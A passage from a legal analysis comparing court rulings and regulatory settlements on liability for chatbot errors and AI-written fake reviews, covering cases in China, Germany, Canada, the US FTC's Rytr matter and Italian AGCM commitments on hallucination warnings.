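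He might still have had a claim for being misled. The court declined to apply Chinese product liability law, which makes the producer of a defective product liable without fault. Government rules from 2023 describe generative AI as a service, and the court gave four reasons why a fault rule suits generative AI better. A general chatbot has no single purpose against which an inspector could test its quality. Wrong information is not normally dangerous enough to justify strict liability. The provider cannot foresee or control individual answers well enough. Strict liability might also hold back the AI industry. Only the last reason is openly about industrial policy, and it would fit least well in a test concerned with the effect on consumers.

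Whether the company was at fault depended on its precautions. The court said providers must strictly screen out illegal and harmful content and warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific alert when a question involves important interests. They must also use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, but need not guarantee it. The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found these measures sufficient. According to CTILS, the court would expect more of services in areas such as healthcare or emotional companionship.

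The user claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had incurred costs in checking the facts and suing, but he produced no evidence of either. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply, which is unsurprising because he had noticed the mistake during the conversation. His claim would have failed on this ground alone, which made it easy for the court to find the company's warnings adequate.

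Sixth Tone's news report *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* called the ruling a precedent. Chinese courts do not generally have to follow one another's decisions, but Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Zhejiang newspaper that the ruling would be very useful to courts in similar cases.

### The company's own fares and someone else's campus

The facts of the two cases are so different that one judge could have reached both results. The decisions therefore do not necessarily show that the Canadian rule favours consumers and the Chinese rule favours industry, although the Hangzhou court's concern for AI companies gives that reading some support.

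Air Canada sets its own refund rules, so Moffatt could expect its answer to be reliable. The airline had already published the correct answer on another page, and it profited from the booking that the wrong answer encouraged. The Chinese provider had no connection with the college and no special knowledge of its campuses, and any applicant could expect the college's own website to be a better source. Moffatt had also bought two expensive tickets, while the user in Hangzhou could not show that he had lost anything.

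The two chatbots also made different kinds of promises. Customers expect an airline's website to state its refund terms, so a reply that sets out a form and a deadline sounds like company policy. They don't expect an app to promise 100,000 yuan if it is wrong about whether a campus exists. But part of the Hangzhou reasoning would apply to both. If software can never be a company's agent or messenger, neither can an airline's chatbot, and the customer would have to win on reasonable reliance or some other ground, as Moffatt did.

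Neither decision applied an unfair-practices statute. China has such a law, and another court in Hangzhou applied it to two companies whose AI tools wrote fake promotional posts, ordering them to pay 100,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). Under an effect-based test, the AI company in the campus case could not have defended itself by showing that it took care or that the user lost nothing. But in the EU, it could have argued that its mistake was not directly connected with selling or supplying anything, because the college pays the app nothing.

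The case does offer a considered view that a prominent, repeated warning can affect whether a user is entitled to rely on an answer. Prominence also concerned the Italian authority when it objected to DeepSeek's single-line English warning.

### A clinic's chatbot and the German ban on misleading practices

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since applied an unfair-practices statute to a chatbot. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On 3 April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. In answer to two further questions, it gave the titles "specialist in aesthetic medicine" and "specialist in aesthetic treatments", neither of which exists. Neither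 doctor had completed any specialist training. Every answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

The regional consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify under Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which puts the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into German law, and won on every point on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify had made a fuller version of Air Canada's defence. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what it answered. It said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which were accurate. It also argued that the answers could not have influenced anyone's choice, because the public knows that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the site.

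The judges turned to a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, to decide whether the answers were the company's own conduct. That case concerned software that assembled contracts from customers' inputs, and the Federal Court had treated its output as the company's conduct although no employee was involved in any particular contract. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software combined passages that people had written, which may not be true of a chatbot. They thought the difference unimportant because Aesthetify had also chosen to use its software and could set limits on it. It had done so after the association complained, taking less than two weeks to switch the chatbot off and have two safeguards added: an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

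Aesthetify was liable however careful it had been, because the judges treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own. German law requires only reasonable precautions from a business that provides a venue for other people's wrongdoing, such as an online marketplace, but the judges held that a chatbot is not another person. They added that the company would have lost even under that standard, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications after years of press coverage of bad cosmetic procedures, and the company itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. The judges left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question. They did not think the questions here were loaded, although the first one contained the false title, so later courts may find it hard to decide which questions are.

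In considering whether the chatbot's answers could influence patients, the judges knew of no general experience that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because machines seem less likely to make mistakes, but they cited no evidence for this. Their other argument, that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers not to believe it, is harder to rebut. Aesthetify relied on what the public knows about AI in general. The case would have been somewhat different if the chat window had displayed a prominent notice, like those in the Hangzhou app.

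The court prohibited Aesthetify from using the three titles, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association €260 for its warning letter. The quick repair did not prevent the order, because German law presumes that a breach may recur until the business signs an undertaking backed by a penalty, and Aesthetify had refused to sign one. The association did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot.

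This judgment is the best evidence so far that the European test works on a chatbot's answers without any adjustment for AI, but it is provisional. No lower court had considered the questions first, because consumer associations bring such cases directly in a higher regional court, as HÄRTING's law firm summary *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final in June. DLA Piper sees the judgment and Moffatt as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements the same as static text. That seems right when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company, but German courts have had more trouble with search engines.

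### Search engines that write their own answers

AI overviews are the summaries that a search engine generates above its list of links. As with the Hangzhou app, people can ask about anything, but as with the clinic's chatbot, many of the answers concern businesses and products.

In January 2026, two German publishing companies discovered that searching Google for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI overview that began with "Yes". It described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as business listings, sent after supposed phone calls. The overview had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention them.

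In LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but the court found that the overview used its own words and structure and contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. It held Google responsible for the result because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It also rejected the argument that users can check the links, since being able to check a false statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. Like the judges in Hamm, it noted that the product would be of little use if everybody knew not to rely on it. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form.

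The claim concerned the publishers' reputation, which German law protects as a company's "personality right", and not the interests of the person searching. The court's attribution of the AI's statements to its operator still carries over to consumer protection law, as does its reliance on general law. The judges found that the EU's AI Act gave the publishers only a right to complain to an authority, so they based the order on general provisions of the Civil Code. A Hamburg court had also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

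The Munich and Hangzhou courts drew opposite conclusions from similar technology. The Hangzhou court treated the app's practice of looking things up before answering as evidence of the provider's care. The Munich court reasoned that an operator whose AI works from identifiable web pages can compare the answer with those pages, and Google had not done so even after the complaint.

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II ruled the other way in its *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI search answers that listed cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The court dismissed both its trademark and its unfair-competition claims. On the trademark claim, it held that the search operator only provided the technical means for showing other people's content, and did not steer the content of the answers or present them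 as part of its own commercial communication. The court held that earning money from the service did not change this result.

Much of the disagreement comes from trademark law, where the test is whether the defendant used the brand name to promote its own business. The facts also differ, since other websites had already compared the perfumes with their imitations, while some of the claims about the publishers appeared on none of the linked pages. But the two courts' descriptions of the technology are hard to reconcile. No company chooses the sentences its language model writes, so if steering an answer required that, Aesthetify should have won in Hamm. If writing the instructions and setting the filters is enough, a search engine operator steers its overviews at least as much as the clinic steered its chatbot.

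## Companies that sell AI tools for writing fake reviews

Aesthetify and Google showed their AI's answers directly to the public, and the dispute was over whose statements those answers were. A company that sells writing software instead gives the text to a customer, who may post it, rewrite it or throw it away. A shopper who later believes a fake review has never dealt with the software company.

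The FTC settled with the American company Rytr in 2024 over its AI tool for writing reviews, but cancelled the settlement a year later. Two courts in Hangzhou held the companies behind a fairly similar product liable for unfair competition, and the case ended with an order to pay 100,000 yuan.

### What Rytr sold

Rytr sells a writing assistant with forms for more than 40 tasks, including emails, blog posts and job descriptions. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. A subscriber chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", and a level of creativity, then typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews to copy. Unlimited use of all the forms cost $29 a month, and the company earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

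The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, announced in September 2024, alleges that the company's software wrote reviews containing specific details unrelated to what the subscriber had typed. Given only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it returned a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Given "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", it described a fair price, a timely installation and help with the insurance paperwork. In another roofing review, the imaginary customer was a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The software made up the customer's experience as well as the wording, as did the chatbot that wrote Dana R.'s praise for the air purifier.

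Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One of the heaviest users produced over 39,200 in December 2022, about 1,260 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands for a business of the same name. It is hard to think of an honest reason for any of this, but the FTC did not identify any review from Rytr that had been posted.

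### Two charges and two dissents

The FTC brought two charges under Section 5. One used the means-and-instrumentalities theory, under which a company that supplies others with the means to deceive consumers breaks the law itself. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

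The other charge was unfairness. The FTC argued that the review form was likely to "pollute the marketplace" with fakes that shoppers could not tell from real reviews, and that the form had no offsetting benefits.

Both charges depended heavily on the FTC's assertion that the form had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". If a product has no honest use, the agency does not have to trace each sale to a victim. For decades it pursued the makers of punch boards, which retailers used to run illegal lotteries, and courts upheld its orders. But if a product has honest uses, the agency needs some other reason to blame the maker for what dishonest customers do. The law firm Kelley Drye judged the theory a departure in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

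Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) accepted the rule for products with no honest use and wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the review form had none. He thought it plainly had one, since a real customer could use the form to get a first draft and then correct the details. He compared the form to the Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to treat selling the recorder as copyright infringement merely because people could copy films with it.

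Ferguson argued that when a product has both honest and dishonest uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. He cited a 1963 decision against Waltham Watch, a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another company. Waltham was liable because it knew the licensee was using the name to mislead buyers and did nothing to stop it. He also cited the FTC's own rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which the agency had proposed to extend to anyone who supplied the means. Commenters warned that this would make innocent suppliers liable, and early in 2024 the FTC dropped the provision and proposed a version that required knowledge or reason to know. It then charged Rytr without alleging that the company knew, or had reason to know, that its customers would deceive anyone.

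His best-known comparison, that the FTC's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and word processors, is less convincing. A pencil does not invent false details, whereas Rytr gave a subscriber who typed "dog shampoo" a review that mentioned a dog and its shiny coat and recommended the product. But his argument about knowledge does not depend on this comparison, and the FTC did not rebut it in its complaint. The agency had figures that might well have shown that Rytr had reason to know, but it used them only to show how many reviews the form could produce.

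*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) focused on unfairness. Holyoak wrote that the FTC had counted drafts and assumed that subscribers posted them unread, although Rytr offered up to three versions to choose from, which suggests that it expected users to read them. She also thought the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits, including for real customers who hate writing. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding, which could remind the reviewer that their dog's shedding had become worse and lead them to say so.

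Holyoak conceded in a footnote that the bulk users' drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them, which leaves a disagreement about evidence. The FTC reported how many reviews the heaviest users generated, but not how many people used Rytr's review form in total or what the lighter users did with it, so nobody can tell whether honest customers were typical or rare. If Rytr's records included the text of the reviews, the FTC could also have searched review sites for matches, but it gave no sign of having done so.

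The FTC does not have to find a deceived shopper, but the lack of evidence that the reviews were posted still mattered, because a draft in a subscriber's account has not reached any consumers. The watchdog Truth in Advertising told the FTC in its comment on the settlement that fake reviews had made markets less efficient. That evidence, like the experiment behind the FTC's reviews rule, concerns fake reviews that shoppers have seen, and it does not show how many of them came from Rytr.

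### The settlement and its reversal

Rytr settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing. It had withdrawn its review-writing form before the FTC announced the case. The ban depended on how Rytr presented a service, so the company could apparently have kept a general writing tool that would produce a review if a user asked for one. Commissioner Holyoak still thought the ban too broad because it also covered honest drafting aids.

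The commissioners approved the order by three votes to two. A year later, on 22 December 2025, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted to set it aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives their legal and policy reasons under separate headings.

The legal reasons largely follow the dissents. The commissioners listed three situations in which courts or the FTC had accepted means-and-instrumentalities liability:

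- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers;
- a supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive;
- a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

They found that the allegations against Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had written no marketing material, its service had honest uses, and the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew of any customer publishing a false review. They also found that the unfairness claim lacked facts showing that substantial injury was likely and made no serious attempt to weigh the benefits.

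The commissioners' point about knowledge is strong, but other parts of their argument are weaker. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged honest uses, including "creating an editable first draft of a review". In the paragraph they cited, the FTC said only that the service produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and it meant this as an accusation. The commissioners also didn't consistently distinguish Rytr's whole platform, which obviously has honest uses, from the review form, which was the subject of the case.

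The policy reasons came from the White House's AI Action Plan, which an executive order had called for in January 2025. In the plan, published that July, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners concluded that the Rytr order did, and repeated Ferguson's warning about strangling a promising technology in its cradle. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, their decision was the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

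The commissioners offered no evidence of how heavy the burden was. The order barred Rytr from offering one of its more than 40 forms, which it had already dropped, and required some record-keeping and reports to the FTC. They may have been thinking mainly of other companies, since Holyoak had warned that businesses study such settlements and change their behaviour in response. As written, though, their policy argument depends on their legal argument that the order corrected no violation, which is why they considered the burden undue. They therefore did not have to decide whether they would cancel a well-founded order that hampered an AI company. They reopened the case when they did because of the plan, and they thought their legal argument allowed it.

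The FTC can reopen an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. The commissioners relied only on the public interest and cited no new facts about Rytr. The company agreed to the cancellation, so nobody had a reason to defend the order, and no court considered the theory. The complaint is therefore poor evidence that makers of review tools break US law, and the cancellation is not much better evidence that they don't. The cancellation does show what the current FTC will pursue. The law firm Reed Smith expects companies under investigation to use the three situations to argue against such charges. A state attorney general could still try the theory under a state statute, although the defendant would cite the FTC's reversal.

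### The Hangzhou writing tool

The Chinese product was also a one-click writing service, which two companies ran as a website, a phone app and a mini-program inside WeChat. Users entered a product's name and main features and received a post of several hundred words written as if by an ordinary customer. Chinese internet users call such posts "grass-planting" notes because they plant a wish to buy something. Membership cost 40 to 168 yuan (roughly 6 to 25 US dollars).

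It differed from Rytr mainly in being built around one social media platform, which the published accounts do not name. According to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*, the tool's modules used names associated with the platform, and its advertising promised copy "in line with the platform's tone". The platform's rules require users to share real experiences. The platform's operator sued the two companies for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the reported rulings concern unfair competition.

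The fullest account is China Youth Daily's *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗* (2026). The Hangzhou Internet Court, which later decided the case of the nonexistent campus, ruled for the platform in February 2025. It ordered the companies to stop and to pay damages and expenses. They appealed, arguing that their technology was neutral, that users' instructions determined what it wrote and that users chose what to do with the result. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected the appeal in August 2025, though the case attracted wide attention only when national media reported it in May 2026. (The technology site LeiTech dates the appeal ruling to August 2024, which would put it before the judgment under appeal.)

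The appeal court first had to identify a legally protected interest of the platform's. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the court found the platform had spent years and a good deal of money building a body of recommendations based on real experience. That content attracted users and gave the platform its commercial advantage, so it counted as a competitive interest under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Tools that filled the site with invented experiences damaged that interest, even if they copied nobody's posts.

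Zhang Zongbin, a judge's assistant on the case, told China Youth Daily that the court then considered four things about the tool. It was generative AI, since a simple instruction produced a finished post. It was designed for commercial use on this platform. It led users towards posts that did not come from real experience. And the companies made money from it through paid membership. Zhang responded to the neutrality defence by saying that a particular use of a technology may not be neutral even if the technology itself is.

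The companies had therefore failed to take the reasonable care that Chinese law expects of a generative AI provider. The provider in the campus case had met the same general duty with warnings and the usual accuracy measures. Zhang recommended similar precautions to companies that make writing tools, including prominent notices about the limits of AI content, a ban on using it for false information and respect for platforms' rules. A notice probably would not have saved these two companies, because their advertising invited users to generate personal recommendations from a list of product features. A warning against posting invented experiences would have contradicted the main reason to buy the service.

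### Whose loss, and what evidence

The Hangzhou result is firmer than anything in the Rytr record because the companies contested the case in two courts and lost in both. The FTC's settlement with Rytr and its later cancellation were both agreements between the agency and a company that preferred not to litigate. The Chinese courts have established that a maker of writing software can be liable for the fake posts it helps to produce, a question no US court has decided.

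It is harder to say what the ruling means for consumer protection law, because the platform sued over its own loss. Consumers figured in the reasoning indirectly, because their trust made the platform valuable. That reasoning protects consumers only when the platform wants honest reviews. A shopping site that earned a commission on every sale might object less to fake positive reviews, and then no one would have the same reason to sue. The FTC can act without a platform's cooperation, but under the unfairness standard it must show substantial injury to consumers, and a platform's loss of business is not enough.

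The difference in plaintiffs probably also affected the evidence. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) reports that the dispute began when the platform discovered that users were posting fabricated recommendations written with the tool. The platform could find these posts on its own pages. In the FTC's case, Rytr's records showed who had generated reviews and how many, but any that were posted would have been scattered across websites that neither Rytr nor the FTC ran.

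Reports of the Hangzhou case do not count the fake posts, estimate how many users were lost or explain the award of 100,000 yuan (under 15,000 US dollars). About 600 subscriptions at the highest membership price would cover it, so the order to stop probably mattered more to the companies than the money. The ruling is good authority that a tool like this is unlawful, but it offers little evidence of how much harm the tool did.

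Yicai's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) describes a Chinese case in which the defendant, a company selling inventory software, itself used AI to write articles about a competitor's product and published them on its own website with links to its own software. People searching for the competitor found the articles and might mistakenly buy from the defendant. A court in Wuxi held that this was unfair competition, and the Supreme People's Court included the decision in a set of model cases in September 2026.

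The defendant had produced tens of thousands of articles this way about the competitor and other companies in the industry, according to CCTV News (2026). It had to pay 3,000 yuan, about 440 US dollars. The judge, Li Hao, said such articles also made it harder for consumers to find useful information, but the plaintiff was again a competitor. The court did not have to consider whether the maker of the AI should have foreseen this use, because the defendant had ordered the articles, published them and profited from the links.

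### How closely a tool must be tied to deception

The Hangzhou court and Ferguson would probably agree that a company offering a general chatbot is not responsible when a customer uses it to write fake reviews, unless something else connects the company to the scheme. Zhang distinguished the platform tool from general writing software, which follows its users' instructions and is not aimed at any particular site. Ferguson would protect any product with honest uses unless its maker knew or had reason to know about the deception.

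Selling a product for a dishonest purpose can be such a connection. Ferguson discussed the Grokster case of 2005, in which the Supreme Court held file-sharing companies liable for copyright infringement because they had distributed their software intending to promote infringement. The Hangzhou companies' module names and advertising similarly pointed to a dishonest purpose. Rytr labelled its form as being for reviews, but the FTC did not allege that it ever suggested anyone should post false ones.

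Rytr would have done better than the Hangzhou companies under the Hangzhou court's approach. It charged for a generative AI service, and its form arguably led people towards reviewing things they had not tried, but it did not aim the form at any one site, so no platform could have complained of being singled out. The Hangzhou companies would also have had some chance of winning under the FTC's present approach. Their tool was not inherently deceptive, because a traveller who had visited a city could have used it to write an honest guide in the platform's style. The case against them would therefore have depended on what they knew about their users.

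The Hangzhou test has a weakness as a model for consumer law. Injury to a platform is easier to see when a tool targets that platform, but the targeting does not make the reviews any more false. A program that invented reviews for every shopping site in the country would mislead more people without targeting any one platform.

For consumers, it matters more who supplies the facts. A program that asks customers what they bought and what went wrong, then writes up their answers, helps them say something true. Rytr's tool needed only a product name and made up the rest. The FTC came close to this distinction when it complained of details with "no relation to the user's input", and so did the Hangzhou court when it considered whether posts came from real experience. Neither turned it into a complete test, understandably, because any general chatbot will also invent a satisfied customer if asked.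 A rule based on invention alone would therefore cover nearly every provider, which is what Ferguson feared.

A workable rule would probably need two conditions, that the product invents the reviewer's experience and that the company offers it for writing reviews. The cancelled Rytr order already contained the second, since it covered only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for them. Ferguson's knowledge requirement would then deal with the remaining cases. A chatbot provider that noticed a customer generating 1,260 reviews a day for fake handbags and kept serving them would look much like Waltham Watch. But a provider that monitors its users closely will know more than one that doesn't, and might face more liability as a result. The words "reason to know" reduce that problem, but nobody has yet tested how far they apply to an AI provider.

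Even a strict rule for dedicated tools might not reduce the number of fake reviews by much. When Rytr introduced its form in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, a shop owner had few other easy ways to generate thousands of them. General chatbots can now do the same. A man who runs several restaurant-review accounts told China Youth Daily that he types in details of the food and surroundings supplied by the restaurant and gets a finished post that includes impressions of a meal he never ate. He earns money when readers buy a meal deal through the link. If a court closed down every tool like the one in Hangzhou, he could soon continue producing these posts.

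### Pursuing the businesses behind the reviews

The US fake-review rule mostly avoids these difficulties because it applies mainly to businesses that create, buy or sell the reviews. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes that the rule came out about five weeks before the Rytr case. The FTC charged Rytr only under Section 5, so the case did not settle whether a software company "creates" a review under the rule when its program writes one for a subscriber.

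The current FTC has not abandoned the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, about half an hour after announcing the Rytr cancellation, the agency announced that it had sent ten companies letters warning of possible violations. The firm could not tell whether the timing was deliberate, but advised businesses not to take the cancellation as a sign that the FTC would go easier on fake reviews. The letters fit Ferguson's position that the law should punish lying with AI exactly as it punishes lying with "quill and parchment".

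A warning letter is not a finding that anyone broke the rule, and the recipient pays nothing unless the FTC takes further action. To win penalties, the agency would still have to prove what the company knew. It will also need evidence of where the reviews came from, since their wording may not show that AI wrote them.

The software company's records are an obvious place to look for evidence against businesses that use its tool to write fake reviews. Rytr's records showed that a subscriber whose business email matched the name of the business under review had generated thousands of reviews. This would have been a promising start for a case against that business, but the FTC used it in the complaint only as an example of what was wrong with Rytr and did not mention any action against the subscriber.

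## Settlements over inaccurate AI answers

Chatbots still sometimes give false answers. Regulators in Italy and the United States have mostly acted against companies that promised customers too much accuracy or warned them too little about errors, rather than trying to punish the errors themselves.

Since 2024, three chatbot companies have agreed to show clearer warnings in Italy. In the US, Pieces Technologies, which summarises hospital records, agreed to explain the error rates it advertises. DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer", paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Regulators settled all five cases without a ruling, so no judge has had to decide whether their reasoning was right.

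### Three chatbots and their missing warnings

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened its three cases in the spring of 2025. The DeepSeek case came first, on 2 April, but became public only in June. According to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out the company's promises, the AGCM published the notice in its bulletin after getting no response to the copy it had sent. By then it had also opened cases against ScaleUp, a Turkish company that runs the chatbot NOVA AI, and Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat.

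The AGCM alleged that the companies had not told users clearly enough that their chatbots could hallucinate, and that this might breach Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Consumer Code. It did not accuse any of them over a particular false answer. The three articles are the Italian versions of the EU directive's general ban on unfair practices and its bans on misleading actions and misleading omissions, respectively. The ban on omissions fits these facts best, since it extends to information that a trader hides.

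DeepSeek had admitted in its terms of use that the chatbot's output "may contain errors or omissions". AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, quotes the AGCM's objections at length. Users could reach the terms only by scrolling to the bottom of the home page and clicking a link, and DeepSeek published them only in English. The home, sign-up and login pages had no warning. The AGCM thought the single English line in the chat window was too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be invented.

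Mistral's chat window had no warning, according to the charges in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025). A help page advised users to check whether answers were accurate, but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach it, and it seemed to exist only in English and French. The AGCM pointed out that Le Chat itself converses well in Italian.

ScaleUp gave no warning anywhere, even in its terms. NOVA AI gives users access to models made by other companies. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that the AGCM inferred from those companies' own warnings that NOVA AI could hallucinate. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the AGCM relied on what the companies themselves had admitted. It therefore did not need to test the chatbots or measure how often they were wrong.

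### Why choosing a free chatbot counts

An omission breaks the law only if it bears on a transactional decision (a "commercial decision" in the Italian code). Opening a free chatbot is not an obvious example of one, and DeepSeek charged nothing and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy.

The AGCM reasoned that choosing one company's chatbot over its competitors' is a commercial decision. In the NOVA AI charges, it added that this is true even when the user pays nothing. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the AGCM cited several Italian court decisions that applied the Consumer Code to free goods and services. The AGCM argued that without a proper warning, people would choose a chatbot in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its answers.

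It also alleged that, because people ask chatbots about health, money and law, a missing warning could affect decisions they make based on the answers. This second argument goes further and fits the directive less well. Buying an unsuitable investment because of a chatbot's answer is a transactional decision in the ordinary sense, but passing on bad legal advice to a friend is not.

According to the AGCM (2026), Mistral disputed the charges, arguing that Italian consumer law did not yet apply to Le Chat. It said it had begun offering the service in Italy only on 29 May 2025, through a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad, and that before then Italians could only reach the website. It also argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate, that new users saw its terms in a pop-up, and that Le Chat generally advised people to verify its answers where necessary.

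Other companies could also argue that everyone knows chatbots make things up, so a missing warning changes nobody's choice and is not an unlawful omission. The judges in Hamm rejected a similar argument from the beauty clinic Aesthetify, although they had no evidence of what the public believes. The AGCM did not have to rule on this argument, because it accepted Mistral's commitments and closed the case without finding an infringement. It closed the other two cases in the same way. Its view that choosing a free chatbot is a commercial decision therefore remains part of an allegation, though a well-supported one.

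### The old notices and the new ones

The companies' main commitment was a permanent warning in Italian next to the box where users type. The new wording below is translated.

| Chatbot | Warning in the chat window when the AGCM opened the case | Warning the AGCM accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" |
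| Le Chat | None | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more" |
| NOVA AI | None | "AI answers may not be accurate", with advice to check them |

The AGCM (2025) thought DeepSeek's new notice would work because it is in the user's language, asks the user to check and openly mentions inaccuracies. The AGCM also approved of the word "always", the lettering and the link to the terms of use.

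The companies also agreed to give people fuller information before they sign up. DeepSeek will repeat its warning above the registration button and translate its terms into Italian. Mistral has put links to its terms on its sign-up and login pages and in the app stores, and promised to translate its whole website. Mistral's terms now state that users should not treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

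DeepSeek will add a line telling users, in Italian, to check its answers on medical, legal and financial matters. It already labelled such answers as AI-generated and "for reference only", so only the use of Italian and the instruction to check are new.

The AGCM was less consistent about language. It had criticised DeepSeek for showing an English notice to people who wrote in Italian, and DeepSeek's new warning will follow the language of the user's question. Mistral's will follow the language of the browser or app. In Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the company said it did not want to set the language from people's prompts, partly for privacy reasons and partly because the interface would keep changing for anyone who writes in several languages. Those are decent reasons, but someone who writes to Le Chat in Italian from a browser set to English will apparently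 still get an English warning.

ScaleUp also faced a charge largely unrelated to hallucinations. It had advertised NOVA AI as "a revolutionary AI chatbot" built on GPT-4o and Gemini, and elsewhere also named Claude and DeepSeek, but it did not explain what subscribers would get that the free versions of those chatbots lacked. AGCM's press release *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reported that ScaleUp would describe NOVA AI as a single interface to other chatbots that does not aggregate or process their answers. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reports that the new slogan nevertheless promises "efficiency of use through aggregation". Presumably the company means that it aggregates the models and not the answers, but customers could understandably miss the difference.

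The commitments are binding. The AGCM can fine a company that breaks them between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it keeps breaking them. DeepSeek has no premises outside China, so the AGCM might find it hard to collect a fine.

### DeepSeek's promise to make fewer mistakes

Only DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations. It described a three-stage plan. Before training a model, it filters out low-quality data. It then trains the model further, using specially written questions and answers and a reward model, which scores answers so that the training discourages invented ones. Once in use, the model can search the web for current information and give priority to authoritative sources.

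The AGCM considered the new warnings sufficient on their own and treated this promise as a welcome extra. It called the plan an experiment in the self-correction of AI models.

It is hard to tell what DeepSeek will do differently. Much of its plan is in the past tense, including the passages on the reward model, the special questions and the web search, so it seems to describe things the company had already done. DeepSeek set no target for its error rate. PPC Land points out that the company has to report that it has taken the measures, but does not have to show that errors have fallen. DeepSeek also promised to hold workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff.

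### Which regulator should have acted

When a practice takes place online, the AGCM has to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. AGCOM declined to give one in all three cases because it thought they fell under its own authority. AGCOM enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy. That act requires online intermediaries, including search engines, to include certain information in their terms, and forbids them from deceiving or manipulating their users.

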